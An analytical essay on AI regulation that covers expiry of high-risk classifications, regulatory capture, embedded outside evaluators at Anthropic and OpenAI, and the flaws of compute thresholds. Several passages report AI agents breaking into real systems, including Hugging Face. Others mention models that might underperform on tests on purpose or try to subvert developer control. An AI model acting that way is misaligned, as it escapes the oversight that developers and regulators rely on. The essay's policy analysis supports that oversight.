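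Expiry dates force a regulator to reconsider a classification, and three drugs left Schedule I when their emergency orders ended. DEA's August 2026 order on three relatives of a kratom compound ends in August 2028 unless the agency extends it or makes it permanent. But Congress kept extending the fentanyl order, so an expiry date is weak when legislators fear blame for letting an order lapse. An AI law could let the high-risk label lapse after 18 months for a model classified on compute alone. If tests had found a dangerous capability, the expiry date should only trigger a review, because a model that can help someone make a weapon doesn't lose that ability when a better model comes out.

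A research exemption should let qualified researchers start after giving notice, as the 2025 drug law does, but without restricting it to research backed by certain funders. It should not relax containment, because the main worry in drug research is stolen samples, whereas Anthropic's models broke into real systems during testing.

Downgrading a whole family of models would do the most to reduce late decisions, because one review could serve several releases. The regulator would have to define the family by measurable limits, such as total growth in effective compute since the last full assessment, and publish the tests new members must pass. Stern found that approval times fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months, after FDA issued guidance for nine types of device, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*. For a model with a useful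 life of a year, a six-month reduction could determine whether its maker applies at all.

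## Capture: who controls the classification

The companies covered by the tests and deadlines that would shorten M's wait have the most to gain from influencing how they are written. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit, for example by keeping competitors out. Later writers have called this regulatory capture.

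Daniel Carpenter and David Moss think people make the accusation too easily. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), they define capture as the repeated steering of regulation away from the public interest and toward the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges it therefore has to do three things:

- say what policy would serve the public, in terms that others can dispute
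- show that actual policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted
- show that the industry tried to bring about the move and plausibly succeeded

A former lobbyist in a senior post isn't enough to show capture, and neither is a decision that happens to please a company. Carpenter and Moss distinguish weak capture, where the rules still do more good than harm, from strong capture, where the public would be better off scrapping or replacing them.

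Their definition covers only industry, but an agency's staff can also favor whatever answer suits the agency's mission, and politicians can impose the answer that helps them. The same three steps apply to these cases, with the agency or the politician in place of industry.

### A police agency and a medical question

The DEA investigates and arrests drug traffickers, and it also decides whether a drug has an accepted medical use. It loses some authority whenever a drug moves to a lower schedule, which gives it a motive to keep drugs in higher schedules, but motive is only part of the test for capture.

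The strongest evidence that the motive mattered concerns the supply of marijuana for research. The University of Mississippi was the only licensed grower, and it worked under a contract with the National Institute on Drug Abuse, which controlled the crop. The institute's spokeswoman told the *New York Times* in 2010 that "our focus is primarily on the negative consequences of marijuana use". In 2001 Lyle Craker, a plant scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, applied to grow marijuana for other researchers. A DEA judge, Mary Ellen Bittner, recommended approval in 2007, but DEA's leadership rejected the recommendation in 2009, and a federal appeals court upheld the rejection in 2013. DEA was therefore demanding well-controlled trials while limiting the material for them. It began licensing other growers in 2021.

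DEA also influenced who could argue about marijuana's schedule. For the hearing it planned in 2024, its administrator chose 25 participants from 163 applicants. Doctors for Drug Policy Reform, a group that DEA turned away, later told a federal court that the agency had invited 12 applicants to fix gaps in their requests, and that nine of them opposed moving marijuana to Schedule III. NORML's exclusion from the 2026 hearing is weaker evidence of bias, because by then DEA was defending that change.

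DEA has a reasonable defense. Its rules offer hearings to people whom a proposal would harm, which favors opponents of the proposal. The 1961 drug treaty requires governments to control cannabis growing closely, and DEA read this as a reason to license few growers. Most importantly, the health department, which has no police mission, agreed with DEA on all five marijuana petitions. That agreement is evidence against the view that DEA's mission distorted the results.

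The health department's role is a better defense of DEA's decisions than of its delays and its control over supply, which the department did not dictate. An AI regulator that both classified models and decided who could get access to them for testing could cause the same problem, even if it never misjudged a model.

### Presidents and schedules

Pressure from Presidents Biden and Trump moved marijuana toward Schedule III. The cannabis industry stood to gain a lot from the change, because federal tax law bars businesses that sell Schedule I or II drugs from deducting ordinary expenses such as rent. In August 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that President Trump had discussed rescheduling at a fundraiser attended by the chief executive of Trulieve, a large cannabis company.

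Motive and contact are both present here, but it is hard to show a shift away from the public interest. The health department had already recommended the move under Biden, and presidential pressure ended the agencies' delay. The worry is that a president could rely on the same treaty power, which let the acting attorney general skip the usual findings, even if the president's own scientists disagreed.

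### Pressure on EPA's scientists

In June 2021, four scientists who assessed new chemicals at the EPA alleged that managers had pressed them to make chemicals look safer than they were. They said managers had deleted hazards such as cancer and miscarriage from assessments or told staff to do so.

In three reports published in September 2024, EPA's inspector general, an internal watchdog, concluded that managers had retaliated against three of the scientists. All three had received poor performance reviews, one had also lost an award, and another had been reassigned against their wishes. Supervisors had called the scientists "piranhas" and "pot-stirrers". The reports did not settle whether managers had wrongly changed the science. A 2023 report from the same office had found that the program lacked complete guidance for its decisions, which makes it harder to prove that any one assessment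 was too soft. President Trump dismissed the inspector general, Sean O'Donnell, in January 2025, along with more than a dozen inspectors general at other agencies.

The timing fits capture by industry, since the scientists' complaints cover a period when EPA was clearing most notices without restriction. But the clearance figures overstate how lenient the agency was, and managers with a backlog had their own reasons to hurry. The evidence that the pressure existed is stronger than the evidence that companies caused it.

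The staffing changes since then look like a classic example of capture. In 2025 Nancy Beck and Lynn Dekleva, who had both worked for the American Chemistry Council, took senior posts in EPA's chemicals office. President Trump nominated Douglas Troutman, an executive at a trade group for makers of cleaning products, to run it. The office was also losing staff, although EPA announced it would transfer more than 130 specialists to help with its chemical and pesticide backlogs.

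Yet the statistics show no sign that decisions became more lenient. EPA was restricting far more new chemicals than in 2019, when a captured office should have been restricting fewer. These counts would not show weaker conditions inside each order or a hazard left out of an assessment, so they are better evidence against strong capture than against weak capture.

### Would a presumption shield large AI developers?

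An industry can gain by weakening regulation, which Carpenter calls corrosive capture, or by using it to keep rivals out, as Stigler described. AI developers could weaken regulation because they produce most of the evidence about their models, and the largest could use it to keep rivals out because they can easily afford to comply.

Larger companies get this cost advantage even if nobody intends it. Suppose the evidence for a downgrade costs $5 million. That is 5.6% of the $90 million M's maker spent on training, but only 0.5% of the $1 billion a larger competitor spent. M's maker also has fewer sales over which to spread the cost.

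Suspicion that large developers want such a barrier grew in May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told senators that the government should license the most capable models. But *Time* reported a month later that OpenAI had lobbied the EU in 2022 against classifying general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk.

The record on particular bills mostly contradicts the barrier theory. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that placed duties on developers of very large models, while Anthropic gave it qualified support after amendments. A company that wanted protection from small rivals had little reason to oppose the bill. Lawmakers have also limited the barrier by exempting smaller firms from the strictest rules, as California did.

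According to federal filings, Meta spent about $24 million on lobbying in 2024, OpenAI $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. The filings list topics and sums but not what the lobbyists asked for, and most of Meta's spending probably had little to do with frontier models. Political donations are easier to interpret. Leading the Future, a political committee that favors light national rules, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stronger safeguards.

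Most of this money and effort has gone into weakening rules, which fits corrosive capture much better than the barrier theory. Anthropic is the most likely exception because it has asked for regulation. But the draft bill it circulated in October 2026 would have let the government block a model only when there was an imminent threat, which would do little to keep competitors out. If lawmakers adopt a presumption of high risk, developers will probably press for a low standard of proof and an easy way to get a lower classification.

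### Who picks and pays the evaluator

A regulator with few staff would probably lean on outside evaluators, so their independence matters as much as its own. The best evidence on what keeps an evaluator honest comes from factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and chose and paid the auditors themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes an experiment with 473 factories. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements.

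Under the old system, auditors commonly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show whether the payment, the random assignment or the second measurement mattered most.

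No AI developer works under a system like that. Anthropic and OpenAI both chose their own evaluators, although some of those evaluators refuse their money. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI agents, relies on donations. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies. Its funders include the UK's AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the EU's AI Office.

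### METR at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees nearly the same access as its own staff. The criteria in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) include expertise and holding no equity in the company under evaluation. The team has company laptops, office space and roughly the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk staff use (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

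Three weeks later METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the study, a wider right than the one it had announced for the embedded team. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk. But METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and it listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Redactions had mattered less in a pilot that spring with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the only redactions important to its conclusions were those it pointed out.

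METR has been willing to contradict Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative answer. METR still accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it disputed a judgment closer to a classification, because it thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

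Readers learned of that disagreement, but METR could not change how Anthropic classified the models. Anthropic compares the arrangement to US bank regulators' practice of stationing examiners inside the largest banks. Those examiners work for an agency that can issue orders, and the bank cannot dismiss them. METR can publish its findings, which bank examiners generally cannot, but it cannot issue orders.

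Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few people, Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, and METR staff have friendships with laboratory staff of a kind that would disqualify an accountant from auditing a client. METR itself disclosed these social ties and said that it works from a research center that also hosts some laboratory staff.

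Making evaluators government employees would not remove this problem. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its supervision of banks. Beim found its staff too deferential, and one employee said that "within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in". METR's published criticisms suggest that friendship has not silenced it so far, but they don't show what a less friendly evaluator would have found.

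### OpenAI's four assessors

Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The agreements OpenAI announced on November 16 are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own subject. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

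Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may not remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can disclose when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

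Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, has a six-week pilot to review OpenAI's internal tests for behavior such as deception. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may publish nothing about such models. The unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

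Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, has the least independent role, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz likens its role to contract work and cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

| Arrangement | Who pays | What the company can redact | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | Narrow categories set beforehand | METR |
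| METR at OpenAI | METR's donors | Confidential information | METR |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Unclear | Confidential information, but not a finding merely for being unfavorable | Apollo, in two reports |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Transluce |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | Confidential information | Goodfire, as the work progresses |
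| US and UK government institutes | Taxpayers | Depends on each agreement | The institute, which decides how much to release |

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Von Arx thinks interviews are important because employees know what an outsider has missed. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

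### Government testers

The US and UK institutes depend on developers for access, though not for money. Both tested early versions of OpenAI's o3 model by agreement, according to the company's answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025). A developer that disliked the results could decline to share its next model, whereas a factory in Gujarat could not refuse its regulator access.

The officials who classify models answer to politicians. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary could block releases under the SAFE AI Act. In early 2026 the Defense Department labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on using Claude for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A government that controlled the high-risk classification could similarly refuse to lower it for a company it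 was in a dispute with. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make this harder, though appeals can take a long time, as they did in the marijuana cases.

### Terms that would make a downgrade credible

In classifying M, who can see the evidence Anthropic redacts matters more than how much the public can read. Anthropic has a fair reason to hide training methods from its competitors, but no reason to hide them from the official who classifies M. The law could require developers to give the regulator the full report and let them redact only the public version.

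The regulator should also see every report the company commissions. Suppose each evaluator has an independent 20% chance of missing a danger in a model. If the company hires three and submits only the most favorable report, the chance that this report misses the danger is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, because only one evaluator has to miss it. If the regulator reads all three reports and acts on any warning, the danger goes undetected only when all three evaluators miss it, which happens 0.8% of the time. Evaluators who share methods would make similar mistakes, so the real benefit would be smaller.

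None of this supplies the first part of Carpenter and Moss's test, a public standard that would show when a decision departs from it. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, wants the evidence made public so that outside scientists can develop those standards. Until they do, a regulator could lower M's class to please its maker, or keep it unchanged to please a president, and defend either decision as expert judgment.

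## Arbitrary thresholds: who falls under the presumption

A numerical threshold leaves officials less room for favoritism than expert judgment does, because whether a model took more than 10^26 operations to train is a question of fact. But the number is only a proxy for danger, which nobody can measure when officials have to decide whether a law covers a product. Other laws also use proxies. US law places fentanyl-related substances in Schedule I based on their molecular structure, new medical devices start in the top risk class, and European chemical rules get stricter as tonnage increases.

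A threshold used as a stand-in for risk can include safe products and miss dangerous ones. It also gives companies a reason to redesign a product to fall below the threshold without making it any safer. US hemp law has had all three problems.

### Hemp and the 0.3% line

In 1976 the botanists Ernest Small and Arthur Cronquist published *A Practical and Natural Taxonomy for Cannabis*, which divided the species into two subspecies. They needed a rule for telling plants grown for fiber and seed from those grown as a drug, and wrote that they "arbitrarily adopt" a concentration of 0.3% THC, by dry weight, in young leaves. Because they were sorting plants, they had no reason to consider how much THC a person could safely eat.

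Congress used the 0.3% figure in 2014 for hemp research programs, and again in 2018 when it took hemp out of Schedule I. The 2018 definition covers the plant and everything made from it, as long as delta-9 THC, the main intoxicating compound, makes up no more than 0.3% of the dry weight.

A 0.3% THC limit works tolerably for a field of plants but badly for food and drink, because a percentage doesn't limit the dose. A 5-gram gummy can hold 15 mg of THC without exceeding 0.3%, and 10 mg is a common single serving in states that license marijuana. A 355-gram can of seltzer with 10 mg has about a hundredth of the THC the limit allows.

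Sellers also used compounds that the definition left out. Chemists can make one of them, the intoxicating delta-8 THC, from cannabidiol. Another, THCA, is plentiful in raw cannabis flower and turns into THC when lit. Flower with 0.2% delta-9 THC and 20% THCA met the 0.3% limit on paper but yields about 18% THC when smoked, much like ordinary marijuana. A farmer whose fiber crop tested at 0.4% had to destroy or rework it, even though it was useless as a drug.

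Congress rewrote the definition of hemp in November 2025, in the package that ended a government shutdown. According to Reed (2026), in *THC ban takes effect in days*, the 0.3% limit will apply to total THC, including THCA, and a finished product may contain no more than 0.4 mg of THC and similar compounds per container. A drink with 10 mg of THC has 25 times that amount. A ban on compounds that the plant cannot naturally produce took effect on November 12, 2026. President Trump signed a delay on September 2 that moved most of the other restrictions to December 11, according to Hasse (2026), in *Trump Just Delayed the Hemp Ban*.

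The new cap is based on something much closer to the danger, but it will also cause false alarms. A 28-gram bottle of cannabidiol oil with 0.01% THC contains 2.8 mg, seven times the limit, though someone taking a thirtieth of it each day gets less than 0.1 mg. The U.S. Hemp Roundtable, an industry group, told Reed that the rules would eliminate 95% of products in its market. A bipartisan Senate bill would instead raise the concentration limit to 1% and add requirements such as a minimum age of 21 and independent testing. Sellers were using the gap in the 2018 law within about two years of its passage, but Congress didn't vote to close it until nearly seven years after the law passed.

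### Tonnes and kilograms

Chemical regulators use quantity as a stand-in for exposure. The EU requires more data at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year, and EPA's low-volume exemption covers up to 10,000 kg a year. Quantity doesn't reflect how toxic a chemical is or how long it lasts, which is presumably why EPA decided in 2021 that it would generally refuse the exemption for PFAS. The EU rule counts each company separately, so ten importers could each bring in 0.9 tonnes of the same substance without registering it.

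There seems to be no published test of whether chemical companies cluster just below these thresholds. Employers in France do cluster just below 50 employees, the size at which many labor rules start. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) showed in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* that the number of firms drops sharply at that size.

AI hardware provides a clearer case of a product designed to fall below a threshold. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of powerful chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Within weeks Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of a restricted chip with that speed cut to 400. A year later the Commerce Department dropped connection speed from the test.

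### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

President Biden's October 2023 order set an interim reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, which no model on the market had crossed. Maldonado finds no strong technical basis for the figure, which California, New York and Illinois have since adopted. EU negotiators settled on 10^25 in December 2023, and the Commission said then that this captured the most advanced models of the day, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Neither threshold was set at a level where anyone had observed a dangerous capability.

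Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. The first model it estimated to be above 10^26 was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and over 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028.

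Nobody outside the companies knows the actual counts for December 2026, and the forecasts for 10^26 may be too high. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article by Anthropic's chief science officer, most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan adds that public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. Kaplan's figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post that cites a clarification on X.

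One commenter on that post thinks Anthropic's largest models probably exceeded the compute threshold, and *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, another LessWrong post, gives a guess of about 1.3 × 10^27 operations for Mythos 5. Still, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, even though several of them are probably stronger than M, which falls inside it. Nothing suggests that Anthropic kept them small to avoid the law, which it had endorsed.

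The lower line, 10^25 operations, could instead cover too many companies. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to this line in a bill that Anthropic had drafted. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". At the price M's maker paid per operation, reaching the line would cost $7.5 million, which many startups can afford. Whether the bill covered them would depend on any other conditions in it, such as revenue and spending tests like those in Anthropic's June proposal.

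### What the count leaves out

When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pretraining, the first stage of training, accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Pretraining compute was then a fair guide to a model's abilities. Developers now get much of their improvement from other methods, which counts of training compute often leave out.

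A threshold based on training compute leaves out the computation done when a model is used. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before answering, and users can also run it many times. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 2% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. An attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked needs only one success, and the repeated attempts don't change the model's training compute.

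Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. If a company used 5 × 10^24 operations to train a small model on M's answers, the small model could gain much of M's ability while staying below both the American and European thresholds. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but Maldonado reports that amendments in March 2026 removed that provision.

Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, can add a dangerous skill with very little compute. In one study, an attacker could substantially improve a hacking agent with less than $50 of compute. A modification that small would usually fall below the EU's one-third compute threshold for making the modifier responsible for the model.

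Using a better measure of pretraining wouldn't solve this. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories set shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Kaplan replied that loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan also warned that if a limit covered only pretraining, developers could get around it by using more reinforcement learning, which may create alignment problems.

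### How fast the lines drift

Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts the gain at about sixfold a year, while *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) implies about threefold. The table shows how many operations are needed to match a model that first took 10^25 operations to train.

| Years later | At sixfold a year | At threefold a year |
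|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 3.7 × 10^23 |

Three years have passed since the EU chose the 10^25 threshold. At the sixfold rate, a developer could now match a model from just above that threshold using fewer than 10^23 operations, the level at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose. Falling hardware prices reduce the cost further. An older estimate by the think tank CNAS, which counts both effects, is that the cost of a given capability falls about a thousandfold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year.

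The drift matters more for abilities known to be dangerous. If training a model with Critical hacking ability takes 6 × 10^26 operations today, then at the sixfold rate it would take 10^26 in a year, which would no longer exceed California's threshold, and 2.8 × 10^24 in three years, well under the EU's.

Whether lawmakers should keep lowering the threshold depends on its purpose. To keep covering every model as capable as the top models of 2023, the EU threshold should have fallen from 10^25 to 4.6 × 10^22. If the aim is to cover only the largest models, it should have risen. Epoch AI found that the largest training runs were growing 4.6-fold a year, which over three years would take the threshold to about 10^27, roughly 20,000 times the lower figure.

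I would raise the threshold for the presumption as the frontier advances, because the case for presuming danger is weakest for abilities that people have used for years. GPT-4 was new in 2023, and many companies have since released models at its level without a catastrophe. But a rising threshold would miss cheap models with an ability that tests have already shown to be dangerous, so a law needs another way to cover them.

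### Other triggers

Lawmakers could replace compute or add something to it. The table applies the main options to M.

| Trigger | Does it cover M? | What could slip past |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 training operations | Yes, but not the equally capable rival | Efficient or distilled models |
| A score on capability tests | M and its rival together, or neither | Untested skills, or a model that underperforms on purpose |
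| At least a tenth of the largest training run | Not if that run took 1.3 × 10^27 operations | Models behind the frontier that are still dangerous |
| More than $500 million in company revenue | Depends on its maker's other business | Dangerous models from small firms |

Capability tests come closest to measuring the danger, and they treat M and its rival alike. But developers can run them only after training, so the tests work better as a second trigger than as the only one. *Legal Considerations* points out that the May 2024 draft of SB 1047 added a performance clause to the compute threshold to avoid missing dangerous models, while the final version added a cost floor to avoid false alarms.

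A compute threshold set relative to the largest training run would keep the number of covered models steady. In Epoch AI's median projection, 11 models released in 2030 would have used more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, while 235 models would be above 10^26 operations by then. But a relative threshold depends on the largest run's compute, which companies keep secret, and one developer's wasteful run would raise the threshold for everyone. A model could also stop being presumed high-risk because a competitor trained a larger one, without anyone showing that the first model was safe.

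Company size is easy to check from financial accounts, and a company can't shrink its revenue as easily as it can trim a training run. California uses company size together with compute. But regulators can learn little about any one model from its developer's size, and efficiency gains increasingly allow smaller firms to build models with dangerous abilities.

Waiting for actual harm is the surest way to avoid false alarms, but it can miss obvious warnings. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet SB 53's threshold for a reportable incident. This may be because the law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California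 to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

All of these thresholds can be updated, but none updates automatically. The European Commission can amend its threshold without new legislation, yet the act's consolidated text of July 27, 2026 still had 10^25. SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment. *Legal Considerations* warns that recent changes in American administrative law make it harder for regulators to update thresholds quickly. For example, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute just because the statute is unclear. A statute that sets a number and clearly authorizes an agency to change it would reduce this problem.

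### Compute as a first filter

The best defense of a compute threshold is that it doesn't have to measure danger accurately if crossing it only leads to further scrutiny. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues for using compute this way, to decide which models get evaluations and risk assessments, whose results then help determine the safeguards. It also recommends that regulators update the threshold and combine it with other measures. Compute is also known before training starts and is harder to manipulate than a benchmark score.

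Kaplan's disclosure weakens this defense for the 10^26 threshold, because a first filter should at least catch models that advance the frontier. The 10^25 threshold probably still catches most of them, but it also flags many more safe models. The harm from these false alarms depends mainly on how easily developers can get a safe model's classification lowered.

Suppose 200 models a year cross the threshold and 190 of them are safe. Each stays commercially useful for 12 months, and the high-risk duties cost its maker $1 million a month.

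| Route down | Cost per safe model | Total for 190 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $12 million | $2.28 billion |
| $5 million of evidence and an eight-month decision | $12 million, because nobody applies | $2.28 billion |
| $500,000 of standard tests and a 45-day decision | $2 million | $380 million |

The slow route to a lower classification again costs more than it saves. With the fast route, the regulator could lower the threshold until it covered 1,000 models, 990 of them safe, and the false alarms would cost $1.98 billion. That is still less than the higher threshold costs when there is no way to lower a model's classification.

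The sums assume that the tests clear every safe model, which no real test does. Quick tests would also be enough only for models far short of dangerous ability, so M, which is close to the frontier, would need a fuller review. EPA's low-volume exemption, with its 30-day limit, works somewhat like the fast route.

Making it easy to lower a model's classification doesn't address dangerous models that stay below the compute threshold. A regulator also needs the power to bring a model under the rules when tests or incidents show it to be dangerous, whatever its compute, as the Commission can by designating one. The regulator would then bear the burden of proof, and would depend on evaluators or the developer's own reports to learn that such a model existed.
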